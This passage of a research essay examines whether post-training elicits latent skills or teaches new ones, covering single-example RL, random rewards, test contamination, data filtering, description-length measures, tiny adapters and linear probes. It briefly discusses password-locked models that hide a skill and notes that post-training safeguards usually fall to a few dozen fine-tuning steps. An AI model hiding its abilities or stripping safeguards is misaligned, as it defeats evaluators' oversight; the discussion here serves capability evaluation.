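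One of their most effective problems asks for a wind speed, and the last step is finding the cube root of 2,048. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. Before training, the model already wrote 12.7 or 12.8 in 64% of its attempts. Training on this problem raised its score on number theory questions from 24.2% to 79.0%. A problem about wind can't teach a model number theory, so the gain is strong evidence of elicitation. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology.

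Much of what the training elicited was the ability to finish an answer properly. Before this training, around 40% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition. The table compares several treatments, and all but the last use the wind problem.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| 20 steps of training towards more varied output, no reward | 63.4% |
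| Reinforcement learning that rewards any readable final answer | 65.4% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards the listed answer | 72.8% |
| The same with 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

Rewarding readable answers, right or wrong, produced about 80% of the gain from rewarding the listed answer. The remaining 7.4 points suggest the training did more than correct the format, but don't show whether it taught the model anything.

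Training on one example still took considerable computation. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at each step, or about 1.9 million by step 1,860, when its score peaked at 74.0%. Wang, Yang and colleagues also chose the wind problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success on each had varied. This selection mattered less than one might expect, since a problem from the very bottom of the ranking still raised the score to 72.2%.

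Counting examples can also mislead because a single example can teach something new. Suppose a model must encode words by shifting every letter the same distance along the alphabet, but doesn't know the distance. There are 25 possible shifts, so it can guess correctly 4% of the time. The example "CAT becomes FDW" shows that the shift is three, and the model can then encode every word. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, and propose measuring the information needed in bits instead of counting examples.

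### Rewards that contain no information

A cleaner test of elicitation removes all information about the task from the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded answers at random. This raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points.

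Random rewards serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. The model trains on the same problems with the same kind of updates, but the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. If its score still rises, the knowledge behind the improvement must have been in the model already. The incorrect rewards are a less clean control because they favour the model's most common wrong answers, which may come from mostly sound solutions.

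Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models mostly scored the same or worse after training with random or incorrect rewards, while the OLMo models improved significantly with correct ones. GRPO therefore doesn't raise every model's score regardless of the reward. Llama may still have the skill, since another method might bring it out.

Random rewards change a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel on average, because an answer is as likely to receive a positive weight as a negative one. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. Outside that range, clipping removes the updates that would move the probability further away and keeps those that bring it back.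 For a token that starts at 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can fall below this range but not rise above it, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the updates that remain outside the range can only raise it. Tokens that already have a high probability therefore tend to become more likely.

One habit that became more common in this way was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained such code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. At the original accuracies, an increase from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score by only about 8 points, so most of the 21.4-point gain must have come from something else.

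Training with random rewards may have helped simply by making the model's output less random. Karan and Du got 69.0% from the same model without further training, by lowering the temperature, while random rewards brought it to about 71%. The two groups used different setups, so this comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, random rewards use training compute to achieve what a decoder setting can achieve without training.

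### The contamination objection

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench problems released after the model, Qwen reproduced none. They argue that random rewards made the model recall memorised answers.

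To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen on them. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded as the problems got longer. Shao and colleagues found similar results. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training cutoff, rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024.

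*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems don't appear among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the objection is about the test problems. The paper also gives a more substantial reply, a mathematical model of how random rewards can help even without contamination. On this account, a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could accidentally reinforce, so the training harms it less.

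*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) casts doubt on that account as a full explanation. The experiment used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, in mid-training. Both learnt from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers that earned a reward was identical, but the results still differed. The cause must be something in the weights that changed during a very small part of pretraining.

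The contamination evidence is too strong for the MATH-500 gains to count as proof of hidden reasoning ability. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that their arithmetic test rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. Long calculations with many decimal places are a different task from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and calls the question open.

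Memorised answers also come from pretraining, so in one sense the contaminated results still fit the ceiling claim. They show that the base model had the answers to those 500 problems, but if T is the task of solving new problems of the same kind, they show very little about whether the model could do T. To tell whether it had the skill or just the answers, an evaluator must test it on problems written after its pretraining.

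### Skills that take a lot of training

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on tasks with objective answers. Performance on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that combine several facts kept improving, roughly as a power law in the number of examples. For mathematics, a handful of examples was enough to give the answers the right style but not to reach the best score.

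Raghavendra and colleagues' result is compatible with *LIMA* because the two studies set different tasks. 1,000 examples may be enough if d is a good rating from a human judge, but too few if it is a high score in mathematics. The result counts against the ceiling claim at small budgets, but it doesn't show that the extra examples taught new skills, because a skill that is present but hard to bring out could produce the same gradual curve. Donoway and colleagues point out that elicitation and teaching can both start from the same score and improve with more data.

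A model that is known to lack the skill but is otherwise similar would provide the missing comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made such models for *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as the ordinary ones on unrelated tests but much worse on questions about the missing material. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

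Safeguards that developers add after pretraining leave the knowledge in the weights and have usually failed within a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards. One would expect this difference if recovering hidden knowledge takes little training and teaching missing knowledge takes a lot.

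A filtered model is best compared with an unfiltered one that has the same design, the same size and nearly all the same training data. A network with random weights has learned neither biology nor English, so it could learn slowly because it can't process the English in the examples. A smaller or older model has a milder version of the same problem. When a filtered model needs far more training than its unfiltered counterpart, the missing text is by far the most likely reason.

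However, the experiment concerns factual knowledge, and the result may not carry over to reasoning. Removing everything that helps a model learn to multiply is much harder than removing most documents about a particular virus. The result also does not show that fine-tuning can never supply the knowledge, since 300 million tokens is a small fraction of a model's pretraining data.

### Controls for a cost measurement

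Suppose a base model scores near zero on three-digit multiplication and reaches 90% after fine-tuning on 200 worked examples. An evaluator should test whether it already had the skill by giving the same training to a control model that lacks it. If the control also reaches 90% after 200 examples, they were enough to teach the skill, and the evaluator can't infer what the base model knew before from its success. If the control needs 20,000, the base model must have started with something useful. That might be multiplication itself, or it might be only times tables and column addition, so the ideal control knows both of these but has never combined them.

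The evaluator should also try training data that doesn't contain the skill, such as the correct additions suggested earlier as a test for prompts. If training on additions brings the model to 90% on multiplication, the model almost certainly had that skill already. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training a locked model on mathematics restored its programming ability. Random rewards serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning, and Shao and colleagues recommend them as "diagnostic controls". Success with such data is much more informative than failure, because a hidden skill may need a more relevant example to surface.

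The evaluator has to fix the data and compute budget in advance. A sensible limit is well below both what the control model needs and what the post-training used.

### Cost as a scale

Even with good controls, nothing in the data marks where elicitation ends and teaching begins. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained several models on problem sets of different sizes. For four of the models, the table shows the smallest of these sets that was enough to reach 50% on MATH-500.

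| Starting model | Score before training | Problems needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 16 (4 were not enough) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | Not reached, even with 1,209 |

Llama, which was already instruction-tuned, started ahead of two of the Qwen models but never reached 50%, so the score before training is a poor guide to how much training a model needs. RLVR on all 1,209 problems brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 57.2%. With d at 50%, the ceiling claim is false for this model if the budget is 4 problems and true if it is 16.

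The required score matters just as much. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the wind problem alone, it reached 69.8% after 60 steps but needed 1,860 to reach 74.0%, so the last four points took about 30 times as many steps as all the earlier training. A curve of score against amount of training, for both the model and a control, is therefore more informative than a statement that the model has or lacks the skill.

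These curves also depend on the training method. The data and compute measured with any one method are an upper bound on what the best possible method would need, and this bound can fall after a developer has released the model. For example, someone who knew only about reinforcement learning would have thought that Olmo-3-7B needed a full training run to do well on MATH-500, until Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that one of the two-token openings described earlier worked as well with no training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but they could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might quickly give them the capability that fine-tuning did not.

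As with prompts and decoders, a failed attempt therefore disproves only the claim that a particular method can surface the skill. A developer who tests a model before release often needs to know whether any method within budget B can surface it, because people who download the weights can use methods that didn't exist at the time of testing.

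## How many bits must be added to the model

To measure how much it takes to bring out a skill, an evaluator needs a common unit for comparing 1,000 training examples, a 2,000-token prompt, and a change to 13 of the model's parameters. All three are information added to the base model, so the evaluator can write each as a string of bits and compare the lengths.

Donoway and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model. Suppose Alice has found a way to make her copy solve 70% of a set of word problems, and wants Bob's copy to do the same. She could send him a prompt to put in front of each problem, a small dataset to train on, or a list of changed weights. If her shortest message is a few hundred bits long, it can't contain much mathematics or English, so most of what the task requires must already be in Bob's copy.

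### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Alice's message as a computer program. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score *d* as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score without any model:

C(T_d) = min { length of P : P scores at least d on T }.

The conditional complexity C(T_d | M) is the same minimum for programs that can also read the weights of model M. The information that M contains about the task is the difference,

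I(T_d; M) = C(T_d) − C(T_d | M),

and M is (b, d)-adaptable to the task if C(T_d | M) is at most b. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that there are many useful tasks with a high C(T_d) to which a pretrained model is (b, d)-adaptable, with b fairly small and d fairly high.

Three-digit multiplication shows why C(T_d) must be high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues run their programs in Python, which can already multiply. A script that reads two numbers and prints their product takes about 50 characters, or 400 bits, and needs no language model. Every model, even one with random weights, is therefore adaptable to multiplication with b = 400, and the definition fails on negative controls for this task. The definition is better suited to word problems in ordinary English, for which nobody knows a short program.

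No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general. The same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, on which Vergara-Browne and colleagues based their definition. But the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound on the minimum, so they looked for short programs of three kinds.

### Three kinds of program

The first kind of program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and puts in front of each question. The prompt is either a list of worked examples or a version of URIAL, the assistant prompt described earlier.

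The second kind contains compressed training examples. The program unpacks a batch, trains the model on it, and moves on to the next. After the last batch, it answers the test questions with the trained model.

The third kind contains new parameters. Most of these programs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. Only the thin matrices need training, and each of their entries takes 16 bits. A variant also learns how many entries to keep and how precisely to store them.

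For the first two kinds, the model itself does the compression. Arithmetic coding uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to send. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015, whereas a code that ignored the model would need 17 bits for any token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The receiver has the same model and can reverse the coding exactly.

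The length of a program also includes its Python script, but not the libraries that the script loads. A researcher could cheat by moving the whole program into a library, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they avoided this.

### What the measurements found

The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Most started from the last checkpoint of the first stage of pretraining, before the mid-training that gave Olmo its worked reasoning. The tasks in the table are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), English–French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable rules such as avoiding commas. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

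| Pretrained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

Without these additions, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, medium-length ones contained training data, and the longest contained parameters.

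The first row is impressive, especially after we subtract the code. The script for a program with a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is of that kind, only about 650 bits are left for the prompt. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so that is about half a bit per problem, far too little to store the answers. The arithmetic and the English must have come from the weights. But some of the gain may come only from finishing answers properly, as it did when Qwen was trained on a single problem.

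Most of the 4,358 bits are code, so the figure also depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That constant hardly matters for a program of several megabytes, but it could easily be larger than a 650-bit prompt.

The last row looks like strong evidence on the other side, because 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) is a lot to add. It is also about the size of SmolLM3, whose 3 billion parameters take 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. A program that long can replace all the model's weights, so it needn't use anything the model learnt in pretraining.

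The true complexity is probably far lower. *BitDelta* (2024) compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that their whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so sending the data and letting the receiver repeat the training would take a hundredth as many bits. The same argument applies to their own 50-billion-bit program, which they produced by training on that dataset. If the receiver could repeat that run exactly, about 30 million bits would give the same model and the same 58.4%.

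Models with random weights served as a negative control. With a random Olmo3-7B, the best score any method reached on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, the random model reached 26.6%, presumably because some rules are easy to obey by accident, so *d* has to be well above that. These figures are also limits of the methods rather than of the model, since a program could contain all the weights of a trained Olmo3-7B, about 112 billion bits, and ignore the random ones.

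Post-training greatly reduced the program length needed. For the post-trained SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the score, while the pretrained Olmo3-7B had needed millions of bits to reach its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to be what it means for post-training to bring out what pretraining taught. They acknowledge, however, that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Both models had also undergone mid-training, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens. If the pretrained checkpoints in this comparison came from the end of the first stage, as in most of the experiments, some of the reduction is due to mid-training.

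We would also expect this reduction if post-training had taught the models something new, because a message to a post-trained model doesn't have to include what post-training already taught it. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at how long the message to the pretrained model was.

### Excess description length

Along with the skill it teaches, a dataset contains incidental wording and noise, which Alice has to send even though they don't help Bob with new problems. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that leaves them out.

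Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure, and Bob already has the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the current model's probabilities and sends it. Both of them train on it, so their models stay identical, and she encodes the second answer with the updated model. If ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) is the number of bits that answer i costs under the model trained on the previous answers, the whole message has length

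MDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i).

After any further training, the final model would still need an average of L_test bits to encode the answer to a new question. The excess description length is

EDL = MDL − n · L_test,

where n is the number of examples. It measures how much of what Alice sent has become a general ability to predict answers.

EDL's first term is the training loss summed over the first pass through the data, measured before each update, and the second is the final test loss times n. Most training programs report losses in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts them to bits. If the loss averages 2 bits per answer over 1,000 answers in the first pass, and 0.5 bits per answer on new ones at the end, EDL is 1,500 bits. If the training answers are random, memorising them doesn't help a model predict new ones, so EDL should be about zero.

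One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows what teaching looks like. Suppose a model has to learn the 100 products of two one-digit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and knows none of them. An unknown product costs 6 bits and a known one costs nothing, and the model knows a product once it has seen it. Training examples come up at random with repeats, so after n examples the model has seen about 100(1 − e^(−n/100)) different products. Alice has paid 6 bits for each of these, and a new question costs 6e^(−n/100) bits on average. Therefore

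EDL ≈ 600(1 − e^(−n/100)) − 6n·e^(−n/100).

| Examples | Bits sent | Final test loss (bits) | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109 | 4.91 | 11 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 379 | 2.21 | 159 | 1.59 |
| 179 | 500 | 1.00 | 321 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.00 | 600 | 0.60 |

With few examples, most of what the model has learnt doesn't apply to the next question. EDL per example rises as the products the model has learnt cover more of the test, peaks at about 179 examples, and then falls because further examples are mostly repeats.

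By comparison, a model that can already shift letters only needs to learn the distance to solve the letter-shifting cipher from the last section. Encoding the first letter of the first answer takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits. That letter reveals the distance, so the rest take no additional bits. EDL therefore stays at about 4.6 bits however many examples follow, and EDL per example falls from the start.

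Donoway and colleagues use EDL to distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example may rise at first. They also report that training only a few parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching.

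Their most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which they knew whether the model had the skill, because they had taught it themselves. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, in a different notation, the amount of information needed to reach these thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026), which measures EDL across several model families and kinds of task, also found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. A few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

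The patterns are less reliable when nobody knows the model's history. A small EDL shows that the model absorbed little information, but that information may still be new, like the cipher's distance.

A rise in EDL per example isn't proof of teaching either. Suppose a hidden skill surfaces slowly because the learning rate is low, and the number of bits needed to encode an answer falls evenly from 6 to zero over 500 examples. If training makes one pass through the data, EDL per example is 0.6 bits after 100 examples and 3 bits after 500, although the model has learnt nothing new. Conversely, an evaluator who began measuring the times-table model at 200 examples would see only the falling part of the curve and might mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training procedure. They also warn that learning an answer format can distort the curve, and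 recommend scoring only the part of each answer that shows the skill.

EDL can't yet be applied to the dispute over RLVR, because it requires a fixed list of correct answers to encode. Donoway and colleagues leave extending it to reinforcement learning for later work.

### Reasoning gains from 13 numbers

For reinforcement learning, one can instead limit how much the weights change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) applied a similar limit to fine-tuning by training only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a model's pretrained score and its score after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands.

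Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and give the directions in which it has the largest effect. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses one list of these numbers for all the adapted matrices and starts them at zero so that the model is unchanged at first.

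Training 13 of these numbers with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model must learn from each kind of training. A written solution contains both the method and its author's phrasing, with nothing to distinguish them. A reward contains at most one bit, which indicates only whether the answer was right. This explanation is plausible, but the written solutions also came from outside the model, which makes them harder to imitate. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers would show whether reinforcement learning itself causes the difference.

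The model's baseline score depends on the setup, which weakens the result as evidence about pretraining. Morris and colleagues also list scores for the same model under another setup, where it starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and 13 numbers raise it to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the first setup may therefore come from adjusting to that setup's prompt or answer format.

Second, this model was already instruction-tuned, so a short message to it is weak evidence about what pretraining supplied. The harder tests include one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apparently in its base version. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K.

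| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With 196 numbers, the instruction-tuned model gets 87% of the gain from full training, and the other model only 29%. With 392 numbers, the second model gets 70%, and 6,272 bits is still very little for a gain of 15.6 points. But a defender of the ceiling claim has to explain the remaining 30%, which even 100,352 numbers don't fully recover. The scores for no training and full training come from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, so small differences may reflect the setup.

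Changing a small share of the parameters can still add many bits to the model. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov found in *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR* that training a random 1% of a model's parameters matched or beat full RLVR training. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% is 70 million numbers, or over a billion bits at 16 bits each, which could hold a great deal of new information.

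### The costs that length leaves out

The number of bits added to a model does not measure the work needed to find them. In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues found the 208 bits by training on 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 rewards. They also tried several learning rates. Nobody could have found the right values by guessing among 2²⁰⁸ possibilities.

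Whether it matters that this definition leaves out the search for the right bits depends on the purpose. A password of ten random letters takes only 47 bits, so under this definition a password-locked model has its hidden skill. That is correct as a description of what the weights contain, but someone without the password might have to try 141 trillion of them. An evaluator who wants to know what such a person could do has to count the search too.

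The search can also add information about the test, as a verifier does when it picks an answer. Choosing the best of a million candidate programs by their test scores adds at most 20 bits, which is small compared with a 650-bit prompt.

A more serious objection is that a short program can run for a very long time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learnt to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules, by playing against itself. The rules and a training loop fit in a fairly short program, so chess has a low complexity even without a language model. A short program could also prove every provable theorem eventually, by checking all possible proofs in order of length until one passed. By this measure, a model with random weights would therefore count as having the skill of theorem proving.

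The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Even 10²⁰ steps add only about 66 bits, so a fixed limit on computation is better for judging a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs run in reasonable time because they only prompt or fine-tune a model, but their definition doesn't limit running time.

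### A refutation at fixed b and d

For a fixed *b*, *d* and time limit, the ceiling claim is that whenever a post-trained model reaches *d*, some program of at most *b* bits also brings its base model to *d*. Finding such a program confirms the claim for that task. Refuting the claim requires showing that no such program exists, which upper bounds can't do, however many methods have failed.

For some tasks, though, a proof is possible. Suppose that after pretraining someone invents 1,000 names and assigns each a random six-digit code, from 000000 to 999999. The list contains about 19,900 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 10,000 bits, and each can get at least 90% of the codes right for only a tiny share of the possible lists, so the chance that any of them does so for the list drawn is below one in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. If fine-tuning then teaches the model 90% of the codes, the ceiling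 claim is false at b = 10,000 and d = 90%.

This refutation is valid but of little interest, because hardly anyone denies that a model can memorise a new list. The proof works because the list is arbitrary and can't be compressed. The claim matters more for methods of reasoning, but these are usually short to state and useful for many problems, and no such count is available for them.

For reasoning, an evaluator can refute the claim only relative to a stated list of methods. The results for SmolLM3 come close to such a refutation. Its post-trained version scored 82.8% on GSM8K, and no program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried brought the pretrained version above 58.4%. With d at 75%, the claim fails for every length they tested. But all their training methods were supervised, and Morris and colleagues found reinforcement learning far more effective when the change to the weights has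 to be small. A better test would add TinyLoRA with GRPO to the list, start from the checkpoint immediately before post-training, and keep GSM8K-style problems out of the post-training data. If the pretrained model still scored below 75% with, say, a million bits, the claim would be doubtful for this task, although a new program under that length could still prove it true by reaching 75%.

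## Reading a skill from internal activations

An evaluator who uses sampling, prompting or fine-tuning judges a base model by its answers. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A model might output the wrong product for 347 × 286 even though its activations contain the right one. Under a definition based on this evidence, a skill is latent in a base model if an evaluator can decode the answer from its activations, whether or not the model outputs it.

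### Activations and linear probes

A transformer represents each token as a list of up to several thousand numbers, which every layer updates. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input and predicts some property. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe gives the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations and w and b are the probe's own parameters. The evaluator trains w and b on labelled examples, leaves the model unchanged, and tests the probe on new examples.

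Suppose that after "347 × 286 =", the activation h₁ is 1 if the first number is even and 0 if it is odd, and h₂ does the same for the second. A product is even if at least one of its factors is, so a probe that outputs "even" whenever h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive is always right. Here the score is 0.5, and the probe correctly outputs "even" for the product, 99,242. The model has only recorded whether each factor is even, and the probe combined the two facts. If the model prints 99,241, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had computed the product's parity but did not output it.

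A stronger probe can compute much more of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Activations generally preserve the input, even in a network with random weights. A probe large enough to carry out long multiplication could therefore produce correct products from the activations of an untrained network. Unless the definition limits the probe, every model counts as having every skill, and the ceiling claim can't be false.

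Allowing only linear probes does not always help. The sum of two numbers is odd if exactly one is odd, and no linear probe on h₁ and h₂ alone gets this right more than 75% of the time. But a random network mixes h₁ and h₂ in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe on enough of these mixtures can succeed. An evaluator should therefore train the same probe on a random network of the same design and compare the two scores.

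### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed also checking how well the probe learns something the model can't know. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, on part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

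| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe learnt arbitrary tags almost as well. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model seems to represent a property. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

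A control task has to rule out the particular shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

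*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's score on random labels measures only the probe's own ability to learn. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Each random tag depends on its word, and the model's activations contain information about the word, so some of that score may come from the model.

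Selectivity also detects only memorisation by the probe. The parity probe has two inputs and couldn't memorise random labels for 810,000 products, so it would be highly selective even though the model never multiplied. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. The representation may encode parity here, but that doesn't mean the model can multiply. A probe trained on the raw digits would expose the problem, because it would find the product's parity just as easily.

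### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They measure what activations R contain about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. A probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Better probes give tighter bounds, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

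They then conclude that activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided different sentences always produce different activations. Processing can't add information, and under that condition it loses none. This makes mutual information useless as a test of skill. The same argument applies to multiplication. Three quarters of products are even, so H(T) for parity is about 0.81 bits. The factors determine the product, so H(T | R) is zero for any network whose activations distinguish the factors. The mutual information is therefore about 0.81 bits for both an excellent model and a random network that meet this condition.

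Pimentel and colleagues infer that researchers need to define how easy information is to extract, and they also suggest subtracting what a simpler representation provides. When they compared BERT, another 2018 language model, with a representation of each word on its own, BERT gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information in only five of eleven languages. For multiplication, the evaluator would subtract what a probe can extract from the two factors before the model processes them.

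In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to send the labels is the step-by-step coding that Alice and Bob used for excess description length, except that only the probe learns.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, evenly split, and probes on two models both end up 97% accurate. At that accuracy, each label takes about 0.19 bits to encode. The probe on model A reaches it after 50 examples and the one on model B after 900. If each label takes a full bit until then, the total description length is about 234 bits for A and 919 for B, even though their final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov used data and an unselective probe from Hewitt and Liang, and report that description length, unlike accuracy, doesn't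 require careful tuning of the probe.

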